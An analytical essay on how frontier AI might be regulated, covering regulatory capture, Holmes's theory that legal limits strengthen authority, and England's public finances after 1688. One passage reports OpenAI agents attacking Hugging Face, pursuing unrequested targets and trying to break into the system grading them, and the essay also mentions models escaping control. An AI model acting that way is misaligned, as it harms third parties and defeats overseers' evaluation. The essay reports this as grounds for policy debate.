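In June Amodei proposed regulating AI along the lines of aviation. A qualified third party would test every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computation, looking for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could be officials, as at the Federal Aviation Administration, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei thought stricter measures might become necessary but did not want to adopt them yet.

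Three months later, Amodei wanted to slow the whole field, both because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

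His September plan relies on embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Embedded evaluators can watch a model being trained and report a broken promise, while an auditor who sees only the finished model has to trust the company's account of the training. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require it of other developers, since no company can safely rely on a rival to slow down if it cannot check that the rival has done so.

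The November proposals would cover more of what companies do internally. As Stanton describes them, a developer would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block internal training and use as well as commercial release. This would close a large gap, because a rule that applies only at release would not stop a company from keeping its best model in-house and using it to build the next. Amodei also wants a law to limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

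Two further provisions count against the idea that he is asking for protection. The November essay, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says that federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. A company seeking protection would have good reason to ask instead for a single national rulebook and immunity for everyone who follows it. However, "in most areas" leaves some room for preemption, and a company can later give up such demands in exchange for votes.

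### Who may block a model, and how

The federal government showed in June 2026 that it can already stop a release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations.

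The episode supports the claim that a power to block changes what a developer does, since Anthropic lost control of a major commercial decision overnight. It is also a warning about what the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call "presidential regulation", which they consider less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A company on good terms with the president might negotiate its way out sooner than one that was not, in which case the government would be choosing winners.

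In June, Amodei proposed that officials be able to block a model only over the four dangers he had listed, and only in light of a third party's assessment. He also proposed protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" but did not say what form it should take. In November, he asked for a well-defined administrative process that would prevent secretive judgements.

Such safeguards slow enforcement. If the government must publish reasons and hear an appeal before it can block a model, a company with good lawyers can keep selling the model while the case goes on. The law could let the block take effect before the appeal, but a wrongly blocked company might then lose months in a market where models quickly go out of date. Amodei holds that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and he has separate proposals for limiting the state's use of it.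 He cites the East India Company as a firm that grew powerful enough to behave like a state.

### Supporters who distrust the companies

Some writers, including Noah, see the companies' influence as itself a reason to legislate. Noah's September article calls for regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not design. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He objects to letting the industry police itself and does not want Amodei to set the pace, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

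Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a new expert agency to regulate AI. They argue that the United States has built up a "regulatory debt" by stretching laws written for other industries to cover new technology, as it did when it used export controls on Anthropic. Their agency would require safety tests and transparency, protect personal data and encourage competition. Because it would be responsible for both safety and competition, it would at least have to notice when a testing rule was driving small firms out of the market.

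Ramzanali and Lenhart are sceptical of a popular alternative, a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one for AI, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. Without a statute and an agency behind it, an AI version would amount to the companies' voluntary policies with a shared administrative office.

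Supporters of binding law disagree about how many companies it should cover. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a proposal to apply frontier AI law to large developers as companies instead of to particular models or uses. That would spare most small firms the fixed costs that worry Sacks. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary now, but call them "wholly incomplete", because AI also depends on data, cloud computing, search engines and app stores that the largest technology companies control. For example, a law that required Google to test its models would not reduce its control of search.

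### What a charge of capture has to prove

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think people conclude too easily that an industry ends up running its regulator. Stigler described this outcome, and a new agency would seem to invite it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) compares that conclusion to convicting a son of his father's murder because neighbours heard the two argue a few days earlier.

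Their definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, requires regulation to move consistently away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To establish capture, a critic must therefore do three things:

- Give a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could overturn.
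- Show that policy shifted away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
- Show that the industry meant to bring about the shift, and did something that plausibly caused it.

A rule that benefits large firms does not by itself meet any of these conditions. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which suited existing stations because it kept out competitors. Scholars long treated the decision as a classic case of capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the historical record and found essentially no evidence that the broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision because it kept costs down and reception clear.

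Carpenter and Moss make a similar objection to the economist Kip Viscusi's argument about cotton dust. Viscusi observed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a workplace dust standard once they had complied with it, presumably because the cost of complying now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that a rule may survive because the public likes it or because American law is hard to change. The firms' silence therefore does not prove Viscusi's explanation, though it could still be right.

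They also separate weak capture from strong capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's conclusion, call capture strong only when it makes a regulation worse than having none. Let B be the benefits of the rule without capture, K its costs, C the harm that capture does, and η the smallest net benefit that would justify having the rule. Capture is strong if

B − K − C < η, or C > B − K − η.

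Suppose an AI audit law would prevent $900 million of harm a year at a cost of $300 million, and legislators want a net benefit of at least $100 million. The law would be worth keeping unless regulatory capture did more than $500 million of damage. If lobbyists weakened the audits and shut out some small firms, at a cost to the public of $200 million, the law would still have a net benefit of $400 million. Even if the damage exceeded $500 million, legislators could try to repair the law before repealing it.

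Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare. They also think companies now try to weaken or prevent regulation, which they call corrosive capture, considerably more often than they seek rules that keep rivals out. Pritzker was alleging corrosive capture when he complained about the lack of federal AI rules, and he would have to meet the same standard of proof as Sacks.

Given this distinction, companies' influence on a law is not enough reason to scrap it. But a law worth keeping can still entrench the leading developers, which is consistent with Peltzman's later view. For frontier AI, any estimate of B is also mostly guesswork, since the main benefit would be preventing disasters that have not happened.

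The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that it can be inferred from the statutes Congress has passed. That works for judging an agency that carries out an existing law, but it cannot show whether Congress's first frontier AI statute would itself serve the companies. Because firms seldom write down improper intentions, a lack of proof does not rule out capture.

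The book's account of how capture happens does suggest a weakness in Amodei's plan. James Kwak's chapter describes cultural capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's worldview and sincerely believe that advancing the industry's agenda serves the public. Evaluators who spend every day among a company's engineers would be exposed to this. The remedies that Moss and Carpenter list include independent experts and officials whose job is to argue the opposite case.

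### From the request to the effect

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues from Amodei's financial stake in AI that regulation would likely entrench Anthropic. The stake is real, but as with Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, the motive for supporting a rule doesn't determine its effect. A rule can bind a company that asked for it purely out of self-interest. A developer might support a power to block models because it expects officials to use it only against others, and then be the first to have a release blocked.

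By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the case against Anthropic is incomplete. The company has acted, since it drafts legislation openly and in June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for its proposals. But federal policy has not yet shifted towards those proposals, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a chilly reception outside the company. The standard also covers Carney's version of the charge, in which the law serves the industry from the start and no agency has to go wrong later.

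*We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) cites Politico's account of a draft bill that Anthropic was showing to federal lawmakers in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that, so it would not have justified a block by itself. Officials would have had to show that something far worse was imminent.

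Merchant calls the bill "a bad joke" for being so weak. Sacks, apparently talking about the same bill, complained that its definition of a frontier model would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Both could be right, because a law that required paperwork from many companies but almost never blocked a model would burden small developers while leaving the leaders free to do nearly everything they do now. By November Amodei was asking for a lower bar, an "unacceptable risk to the public", and for a power that also covered models used internally. A statute with that wording would take many more decisions away from Anthropic than its October draft would.

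## The case that legal limits strengthen the authority that accepts them

A developer that hands decisions to a regulator may end up with more authority, because customers, investors and governments may trust it with more once they know that someone can stop it. Political theorists have long made the same argument about kings and states. A company could gain in this way even if it had no rivals, whereas in the theory of regulatory capture it gains because a rule hurts its rivals or keeps them out.

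### Bodin's advice to kings

Holmes (1995), in *Passions and Constraint*, developed a general theory in which a government that accepts limits can be more powerful than one that has none. He built it on a warning from the French lawyer Jean Bodin, whom most readers know as a theorist of absolute monarchy. In his *Six Books of the Commonwealth*, published in 1576 during the wars between French Catholics and Protestants, Bodin held that a sovereign makes law without anyone's consent and is not subject to his own laws, since he can always repeal them. But he also warned kings not to use this power to the full.

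As Holmes reads him, Bodin gave the king selfish reasons for restraint. According to the summary in St. John's review of *Passions and Constraint*, a king should not try to save souls or punish heretics, because the attempt fails and provokes rebellion. He should also keep the Estates, the assemblies of clergy, nobles and commoners. In Book III of *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), Bodin writes that a king can hardly raise money or troops without them, and that even people who want to abolish the Estates turn to them in an emergency. Subjects use the assemblies to expose frauds that officials commit in the king's name. They also take pride in being heard, even when the king refuses their requests.

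These limits were weaker than a modern regulator's. Bodin wanted the king's council to advise but never command, because councillors who could carry out their own advice would be the real rulers. Taxation was an exception, since he thought no prince could levy taxes at will. When Henry III made two requests for money to the Estates General in 1577, Bodin opposed both as a deputy for the commoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Bodin*. So an assembly that can help a king raise money can also obstruct him.

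Some scholars read Bodin differently from Holmes. The encyclopedia entry presents Bodin as accepting religious toleration only until France could reunite in one faith, which is hard to reconcile with Holmes's picture of a king who doesn't interfere with his subjects' religion. Tessarolo and Arum argue that Bodin's sovereigns were under binding and enforceable legal constraints, which would make restraint a duty as well as a shrewd policy. Holmes's claim that limits strengthen power could still be right even if he misreads Bodin.

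### Gaining by giving up a choice

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling showed how a person can gain by giving up one of his own options. In one example, a buyer willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would walk away, and a seller who knows this has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. The commitment fails if the seller can pay the third party to cancel the bet, so whoever holds such a commitment must be hard to bargain with.

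Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. A corporation needs this right to get loans and contracts, because nobody will risk money on a partner that no court can hold to its word. A hospital likewise has little reason to give patient records to an AI developer that it could not sue. Amodei's proposal to leave developers open to lawsuits over carelessness would preserve this advantage, although it would also expose Anthropic to claims.

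The usual image for self-binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster wrote an influential book on the idea in 1979, but later changed his mind about applying it to constitutions. His mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, had objected that politicians only ever want to tie other people's hands. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) thought Seip exaggerated, but came to find his view more accurate than the idea that constitution writers mainly restrain themselves. He pointed out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would likewise bind both Anthropic and every other developer.

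### Cheaper credit and easier cooperation

Credit is the clearest case of a ruler gaining from a limit. Suppose lenders want an average return of 5 per cent and lose everything if the ruler defaults. If p is the chance of repayment, they will charge an interest rate r such that

p(1 + r) = 1.05, or r = 1.05/p − 1.

Two rulers can each afford 1 million a year in interest. One can default whenever he likes, while a court or parliament can usually make the other pay.

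| | Ruler who can default freely | Ruler whom others can make pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repayment | 90% | 99% |
| Interest rate | 16.7% | 6.1% |
| Debt that 1 million of interest supports | 6 million | 16.5 million |
| Owed after a year, with interest | 7 million | 17.5 million |

The second ruler has lost the freedom to default, but he can borrow nearly three times as much from the same taxes, even though his lenders still expect 5 per cent on average. Douglass North and Barry Weingast gave a similar explanation for England's borrowing after 1688. But the better the limit works, the more the ruler stands to gain by breaking it. The bottom row of the table shows that default would save the second ruler 17.5 million instead of 7 million.

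AI developers need lenders too, because they pay for data centres long before the revenue arrives. But the argument applies equally to customers. In an invented example, a bank expects to save $8 million a year by using a model and would lose $50 million if the model failed badly. If the bank puts the chance of failure at 10 per cent, it expects to lose $5 million and will pay at most $3 million for the model. If independent tests persuade it that the chance is only 1 per cent, it will pay up to $7.5 million. Trust will matter a great deal wherever one failure costs much more than a year of normal use saves.

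A ruler who has the money can keep a promise to repay by deciding to, but a developer can't make its model behave just by deciding that it should. The law can require tests and compensation, but it can't make an unreliable model reliable. Schelling noticed that people who can't observe whether a promise has been kept have to bargain over something they can observe, as when an employer pays a salesman for his sales instead of his effort. AI audits similarly use test results as a proxy for safe behaviour, and a developer might achieve good results without making its model safe.

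The effect on competition depends on which developers the law covers. If every developer must pass the same tests, customers will trust all of them more, and no developer will gain on another. If the law exempts small developers, only the large ones will have an official audit to show customers. An exemption would spare a start-up the fixed costs that worry Sacks, but might still leave it at a disadvantage with banks and hospitals. The start-up could volunteer for an audit, but would have to pay for it.

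### Obedience and legitimacy

A government would need too many soldiers to rule by force alone. The German sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (1922) that stable authority also needs legitimacy, meaning people's belief that it has a right to command. He distinguished three grounds for this belief: long custom, devotion to an extraordinary leader, and confidence in legal rules. Where authority rests on legal rules, people obey an office, and its holder must also follow the rules. Bodin had similarly warned that subjects treat edicts with contempt if the king issues them against his council's advice.

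Charles Black, an American constitutional lawyer, applied the idea to courts in *The People and the Court* (1960). He thought the Supreme Court's main function had been "that of validation, not that of invalidation", although most people think of judicial review as a way to stop governments. Konvitz notes in *Law of the Land*, a review of Black's work, that the Court had struck down only two or three acts of Congress since 1937. When the Court upholds a disputed law, the law's opponents have a reason to accept it. Black added that this works only if the Court really could have ruled the other way.

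The same condition applies to AI audits. Suppose 20 in every 100 models have a serious flaw, and auditors pass every sound model. A strict auditor who catches 16 of the flawed models passes 84 models, 4 of them flawed, so a model that passes has about a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw. A lax auditor who catches only 2 passes 98 models, 18 of them flawed, so the chance is still about 18 per cent.

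Customers and voters may not know whether an auditor is strict or lax. If they trust a lax one, the developer gains legitimacy with almost no restraint. A law requiring such audits would entrench the developer without excluding any competitors, so a study that only counted competitors would not detect the entrenchment.

Weber was writing about obedience, which nobody owes to a company. His theory fits best where a developer makes decisions for people who are not its customers. Anthropic, for example, could decide who would learn of the weakness its models had found in new encryption standards. A legal procedure for such disclosures would limit the company's discretion, but it might also lead people to accept that a private company should have this role.

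### Better information and fewer errors

In *Can Constitutions Think?*, Holmes argues that constitutions took hold more because rulers make mistakes than because they become tyrants. People hate to admit their own errors but are happy to point out other people's. A good constitution therefore gives the power to correct mistakes to someone other than the person who makes them.

Holmes takes one of his examples from Bodin. The French king struggled to find out what his agents in the provinces were doing, and a second set of officials to watch them would have been no easier to control. But deputies in the Estates could complain about the king's agents without fear of punishment, so the king learned things that his own administration would have hidden. Holmes also cites articles that Weber published in 1917, which blamed Bismarck for weakening the German parliament so much that its members could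 neither discover nor correct what the ministries were deciding. Holmes links this weakness to Germany's defeat in the First World War. The link is hard to test, because Germany was also fighting a larger and richer coalition.

Like Bodin's king, the head of an AI company may not hear bad news from subordinates. Engineers who are late with a model may not want to report a bad test result, and their managers may not want to pass it on. The whistleblower rules in the American state laws resemble the deputies' immunity, and an outside evaluator has less reason than an employee to please the boss. Even a company that cared only about profit might want to learn of a fault before its customers did.

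But the deputies complained to the king, whereas a developer's auditors and whistleblowers may also inform regulators, and their findings can reach plaintiffs. A company that fears lawsuits may tell its staff to write less down, and it will then know less. Legislators could prevent plaintiffs from using incident reports in court, but people harmed by a model would lose some of their best evidence.

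### Deeper administrative reach

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power in *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984). Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the ability to carry out decisions throughout a territory. An emperor could have someone nearby beheaded but might not know what was happening in a distant village. A modern democratic government cannot execute people on a whim, but it knows what most of them earn and collects tax from their wages before they receive them.

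Mann's distinction shows that a state can be weak in one way and strong in the other, but it doesn't show that giving up despotic power extends a state's reach, and the Soviet Union had a great deal of both. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered a causal account in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), arguing that a state and its society can strengthen each other if neither is much more powerful than the other. Citizens who can restrain the state are willing to let it do more, and as it does more they organise better to monitor it. A state much stronger than its society becomes despotic, and a much weaker one cannot govern.

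For a developer, reach means access to hospital records, tax offices, power grids or military networks. The institutions that run these are more likely to admit a company under legal supervision. Once their staff and software depend on its models, switching will be expensive. The company might then have to follow more rules than before and be much harder to replace. On Acemoglu and Robinson's account, this is safe only if the company's overseers grow more capable along with it. A regulator that cannot evaluate a model without the developer's help has already fallen behind. Citizens can also vote on who governs them, whereas patients have no say in which AI company their hospital uses.

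### A company does not make the law that binds it

In Bodin's account, a king could repeal his own laws but had to keep his agreements with his subjects, because changing those required the consent of both sides. A developer's voluntary safety policy is like one of the king's laws, since the company can rewrite it, while a contract is like one of his agreements. A statute ought to reassure people more than a voluntary policy does, because the company cannot repeal it.

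A king who limited himself could choose limits that his lenders or subjects cared about. A company has to accept whatever the legislature passes, which may cost a lot and reassure nobody. It could try to avoid this by drafting the law itself, as Anthropic has done. But the more influence a developer has over the law, the more it resembles a king who can change the rules, and the less reason outsiders have to trust the limit. If Holmes is right, a leading company therefore has a selfish reason to want a law that it did not write.

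### Efficient at what?

In *More Liberal Than Thou* (*The Mises Review*, 1998), published by a libertarian institute, David Gordon objects to Holmes's claim that a limited state is more effective than an unlimited one. He asks "Efficient at what?", since the two kinds of state attempt different things. A law that protects property doesn't help a king who wants to confiscate his nobles' land, however cheaply it lets him borrow.

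The best reply is that some resources are useful for almost any purpose. The two rulers in the credit example can be compared because both want to borrow, and one can borrow 10.5 million more. Information and willing obedience are similarly useful. But Gordon's question still has to be answered for each law. A ban on selling facial recognition to the police cannot help a developer make those sales, but it might help the developer sell other products to people who dislike surveillance.

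In *Liberalism and the Discipline of Power*, Starr makes a more careful version of Holmes's claim. He distinguishes "power over" other people from the "power to" achieve something, and argues that limiting the first gives a society more of the second. This gain goes to society as a whole, and the ruler may get only part of it. His claim is also about liberal limits taken together, not about each one. So even if Starr is right about the rise of liberal states, a particular AI law could weaken the companies it covers.

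Gordon also points out that many classical liberals wanted to limit the state because they feared it, not to strengthen it. Many supporters of AI regulation feel the same way about Anthropic and OpenAI. If Holmes's theory applies to companies, a law that restrains these two could also help them grow.

### The key within reach

The political philosopher Anthony de Jasay doubted that a government can bind itself at all. In Cato Unbound's *Government, Bound or Unbound?*, he compares a constitution to a chastity belt whose wearer can reach the key, so that it causes some delay but prevents nothing. A government that controls the only army has to enforce the rules against itself. De Jasay expected governments to respect limits on things they did not much want to do and to evade the others.

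Michael Munger replied in Cato Unbound's *Can an Omnipotent Government Make a Rock Bigger Than It Can Lift?* that rulers often want binding limits, because they gain from cheaper borrowing and other cooperation. He also thinks a state can limit itself by dividing control among officials. If three officials must each enter a code to launch nuclear weapons, the state remains enormously powerful but none of them can use the weapons alone. De Jasay's essay had already questioned such arrangements, arguing that the separate branches of a government do not have separate armies. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson says that we still need to explain why powerful officials are willing to keep constitutional rules.

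A simple calculation illustrates Munger's point about self-interest. If a good reputation is worth B a year to a company, and the company discounts future income at a yearly rate d, the reputation is worth B/d today. At $1 billion a year and a rate of 10 per cent, it is worth $10 billion. The company will follow a rule it could break as long as breaking it would gain less than $10 billion. This protects the public against ordinary temptations. But a developer that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead might value that lead at far more than that, and might not expect to need its reputation afterwards.

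A statute answers part of de Jasay's objection, because the government, not the company, has the power to remove the limit. But the government may be willing to remove it, as it was when it negotiated an end to the June export controls on Anthropic's models. In Schelling's terms, the third party was available to bargain. A developer may also call for strict rules one year and ask officials for an exemption the next. Pelc (2026), in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students a similar question: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust?

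Legal limits that a ruler cannot undo have their own dangers. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza's example of Persian kings who could not repeal their own laws. In the biblical story he cites, officials who are jealous of Daniel want to get rid of him, so they write a law forbidding prayer to anyone but the king and persuade King Darius to enact it. Because Darius cannot repeal the law, he cannot save Daniel from the lions.

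De Jasay did accept that some limits hold. Governments avoid very high taxes because skilled people and capital would leave, and for more than a century many of them avoided repeated deficits because people believed deficits led to ruin. The risk that engineers would resign or customers would cancel might restrain a developer in the same way. Even a limit that only causes delay may be useful for AI, since Amodei is asking for a delay of two or three months.

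### Where the three views part

Critics who fear capture, supporters of binding law and followers of Holmes could all accept that an AI law would impose costs and change what developers do. They disagree on five main points:

- **Whether limits strengthened states.** Holmes and Starr think legal limits helped make some states powerful. But states that were already rich and secure may simply have found limits easier to accept.
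- **Whether limits bind when enforcement is weak.** De Jasay expects a ruler or company to break a rule once enough is at stake. Munger expects self-interest and divided power to hold it back.
- **Whether rules raise concentration.** Critics such as Sacks expect compliance costs to drive out small firms. If Holmes is right, large developers could also pull ahead because customers trust them more, so a more concentrated market would not by itself prove that costs were the cause.
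- **Who writes the rules.** Stigler's followers expect the industry to get most of what it wants. Carpenter and Moss want proof in each case, and Holmes's theory implies that a company gains less trust from a law it wrote for itself.
- **Whether design decides.** A high threshold, a strict auditor or a large fine may matter more than the choice between regulating and not regulating. If so, each view could be right about some AI laws and wrong about others.

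## Did legal limits make European states stronger?

England after 1688 is the best-known case of a government that seems to have gained power by accepting limits. In the Glorious Revolution that year, William of Orange, the leading figure in the Dutch Republic, landed with an army, and King James II fled to France. Parliament gave the throne to William and his wife Mary on terms that strengthened Parliament and the courts. Nine years after the revolution, the government owed almost 17 times as much as before, mostly to willing lenders.

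### What Parliament and the courts gained

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that the new limits on the Crown made this borrowing possible. Earlier Stuart kings had treated their lenders badly. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. A year later he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then stopped paying interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 per cent, and did not repay the loan until 1628.

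A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay, but North and Weingast think this reason often fails when it matters most. A king who may lose his throne in a war cares little about the loans he might want in ten years. A king can also do without his old lenders once he finds a new source of money. Edward I, for example, seized the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

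After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to raise a new tax or change the terms of a loan. Parliament could audit his spending, and he could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. These limits let the wealthy men whom Parliament represented block a default that would hurt them. In return for them, Parliament voted the king, William III, enough tax to fight a major war against France.

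In 1694 the government let a group of its lenders form the Bank of England, which handled its loans. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent, and it would have had to stop its own payments if the government had missed its interest payments. A king who defaulted on one loan would therefore have struggled to draw on the next.

North and Weingast's figures show how quickly public finance changed:

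| | 1688 | 1697 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly government spending | £1.8 million | £7.9 million |
| Government debt | £1 million | £16.7 million |
| Debt as a share of national income | 2–3% | about 40% |
| Interest rate | 6–30% on small, short loans | 6.3% on a long loan of £1.4 million |

The interest rate on the English government's long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s. Lenders normally charge more when a borrower suddenly wants far more money, but they charged the government less, so North and Weingast concluded that lenders had come to see it as a much safer borrower. North and Weingast also think England could not have defeated France without the borrowed money.

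However, their own list of loans shows that interest rates are an imperfect guide. In March 1694 the government borrowed £1 million at 14 per cent and £1.2 million at 8 per cent. The constitution was the same for both loans, so it can't explain the gap. The lenders who accepted 8 per cent founded the Bank of England, and they received a valuable charter as well as the interest.

### What critics found in the interest rates

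North and Weingast also claimed that 1688 made private property safer. Investors demand higher returns when they fear that a king will seize their property, so returns should have dropped if that danger disappeared in 1688. In *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), Gregory Clark looked for such a drop in the returns on land, houses, private bonds and other assets that English charities owned between 1540 and 1837, and found none. According to Temin and Voth (2008), Stephen Quinn also denied that private interest rates fell around 1688.

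Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, objects that a greedy king would probably have left charities alone, so their returns may not show how much danger other owners faced. Clark's result still makes it hard to believe that property in general had been insecure. The result matters less to whether the government grew stronger, because borrowing can become easier for a state without becoming easier for private borrowers.

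In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) tested the claim about public borrowing more directly. They followed British government debt from 1690 to 1790 and found that interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars. British rates also rose and fell with Dutch ones, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

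Interest rates in London had also been falling long before William arrived. Sussman (2022), in *Financial Developments in London in the Seventeenth Century*, collected the rates that the city's governing corporation paid its lenders, mostly between 1638 and 1683. London rates fell by 3.5 percentage points during the century and briefly reached 4 per cent around 1680, close to the rate in Amsterdam. The two cities' rates diverged again after 1688 and stayed apart until the 1730s. Part of the later fall to 3 per cent was therefore a return to what a trusted London borrower had already paid. The comparison is not quite fair to the later government, because lenders had evidently trusted the corporation too much: it stopped paying interest on its unsecured debt in 1683.

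Another objection is that a veto in Parliament protects lenders only if enough members want to use it. Landowners who paid the taxes that covered the interest might have preferred a default. Stasavage argues that lenders were safe because they belonged to the Whig party. This was a wider coalition that also agreed on religion and foreign policy, and its leaders could make members vote together. *Partisan politics and public debt* (Stasavage, 2007) found that the government's credibility depended more immediately on party preferences than on institutions. The Revolution may have started the change in public finance, but the Whigs consolidated it only in 1715, when they began a long period of one-party rule.

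Whig rule fits the timing of the fall in government interest rates better than the constitution does. But Britain had also made peace in 1713, which Sussman and Yafeh consider the reason rates fell. Whig rule began only two years later, too soon after the peace to tell their effects apart.

### Loans that nobody would have made before

Cox defends the idea that 1688 was a turning point, but he thinks North and Weingast partly misunderstood what changed. He also thinks their critics relied too much on interest rates. A lender who distrusts a king gains little by charging him more, since a higher rate makes default more tempting. It is safer to lend him less, or for a shorter time. Interest rates also exist only for loans that were made, so the amount borrowed is better evidence of trust.

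By that test the change was sudden. England had no long-term debt backed by taxes until 1693, when William accepted that he could not issue such debt without Parliament. This debt reached £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715. Cox separates long-term loans from short-term ones and finds that interest rates on the long-term loans also fell promptly, from 13.5 per cent in 1694 to 8.5 per cent in 1699.

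Cox puts the greatest weight on a limit that North and Weingast did not discuss. Parliament had granted James II most of his revenue for life. It granted William the customs duties for six months, then another six, then one year, four years and five. William had to keep Parliament content or lose a large part of his income. Cox measures this dependence as

[T / (1 + r)ⁿ] / (P + T),

where T is the yearly revenue that Parliament can end in n years, P is the revenue it cannot end, and r is the rate at which the king discounts the future. William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, of which Cox counts £0.69 million as permanent and £2.21 million as revenue that could end within a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the result is (2.21 / 1.1) / 2.9, or 69 per cent. For James it was 7 per cent.

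Parliament granted the Crown much more money once it had the power to withhold it. Tax receipts, which had averaged £1.53 million between 1665 and 1685, more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. William was at war with France for most of the 1690s, which would have raised taxes under any constitution. Even after the war, in 1699 and 1700, Parliament authorised yearly loans worth 46 per cent of the Crown's income, compared with about 5 per cent under James.

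Cox's evidence makes it likely that the limits helped the government raise money, even if they did not let it borrow cheaply for another generation. The limits also helped entrench the companies that lent to it. Until the late 1740s, the Bank of England, the New East India Company and the South Sea Company held over 90 per cent of the funded debt. Each had a state charter, and the government repeatedly negotiated its debts together with the Bank's privileges.

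### The tax collectors

The government also needed people to collect the taxes that paid the interest. In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer showed that Britain built an unusually effective tax administration under parliamentary control. Its largest branch collected the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, salt, candles and soap. That branch grew from about 1,200 full-time staff in 1690 to almost 5,000 by the early 1780s. Officers visited breweries to measure the vats, and supervisors checked their records.

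Brewer rejected the idea that Britain won its wars with a small state. The British paid heavier taxes than the French, whose king faced no parliament. He thought Parliament's demands for accounts made officials more careful, and that people paid taxes more readily when their representatives had agreed to them. North and Weingast thought the destruction of the royal administration in 1641 had made it hard for either the Crown or Parliament to interfere with private rights, because many interests would have opposed rebuilding it. The excise is hard to reconcile with this part of their argument, because it shows that Parliament was willing to build a large and intrusive administration that it could control.

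Some of the credit belongs to earlier governments. Parliament introduced the excise during the Civil War of the 1640s. Charles II took customs collection away from private contractors in 1671 and excise collection in 1683. William inherited both services, so limits on the Crown probably helped an existing tax system grow but did not create it.

### Eleven countries compared

England alone can't show whether limits usually strengthen governments. *Fiscal Centralization, Limited Government, and Public Revenues in Europe, 1650–1913* (Dincecco 2009) compares eleven countries. It classes a government as limited from the year its parliament gained a stable right to control the national budget annually. It also records when each country completed fiscal centralisation, the point at which its national government began to collect taxes at uniform rates everywhere. Before that, kings had to bargain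 over taxes with each province, and every province hoped that the others would pay.

| Type of state | Average yearly revenue per person, in grams of gold |
|---|---|
| Separate local taxes, absolute ruler | 2.40 |
| Uniform taxes, absolute ruler | 7.68 |
| Separate local taxes, limited government | 12.15 |
| Uniform taxes, limited government | 12.56 |

The raw averages exaggerate the effect of limits, because most limited governments date from the nineteenth century, when states were richer. The Dutch Republic is also the only limited government with separate local taxes. In Dincecco's statistical tests, which control for other influences on revenue, the combination of uniform taxes and limited government is still associated with significantly higher revenue.

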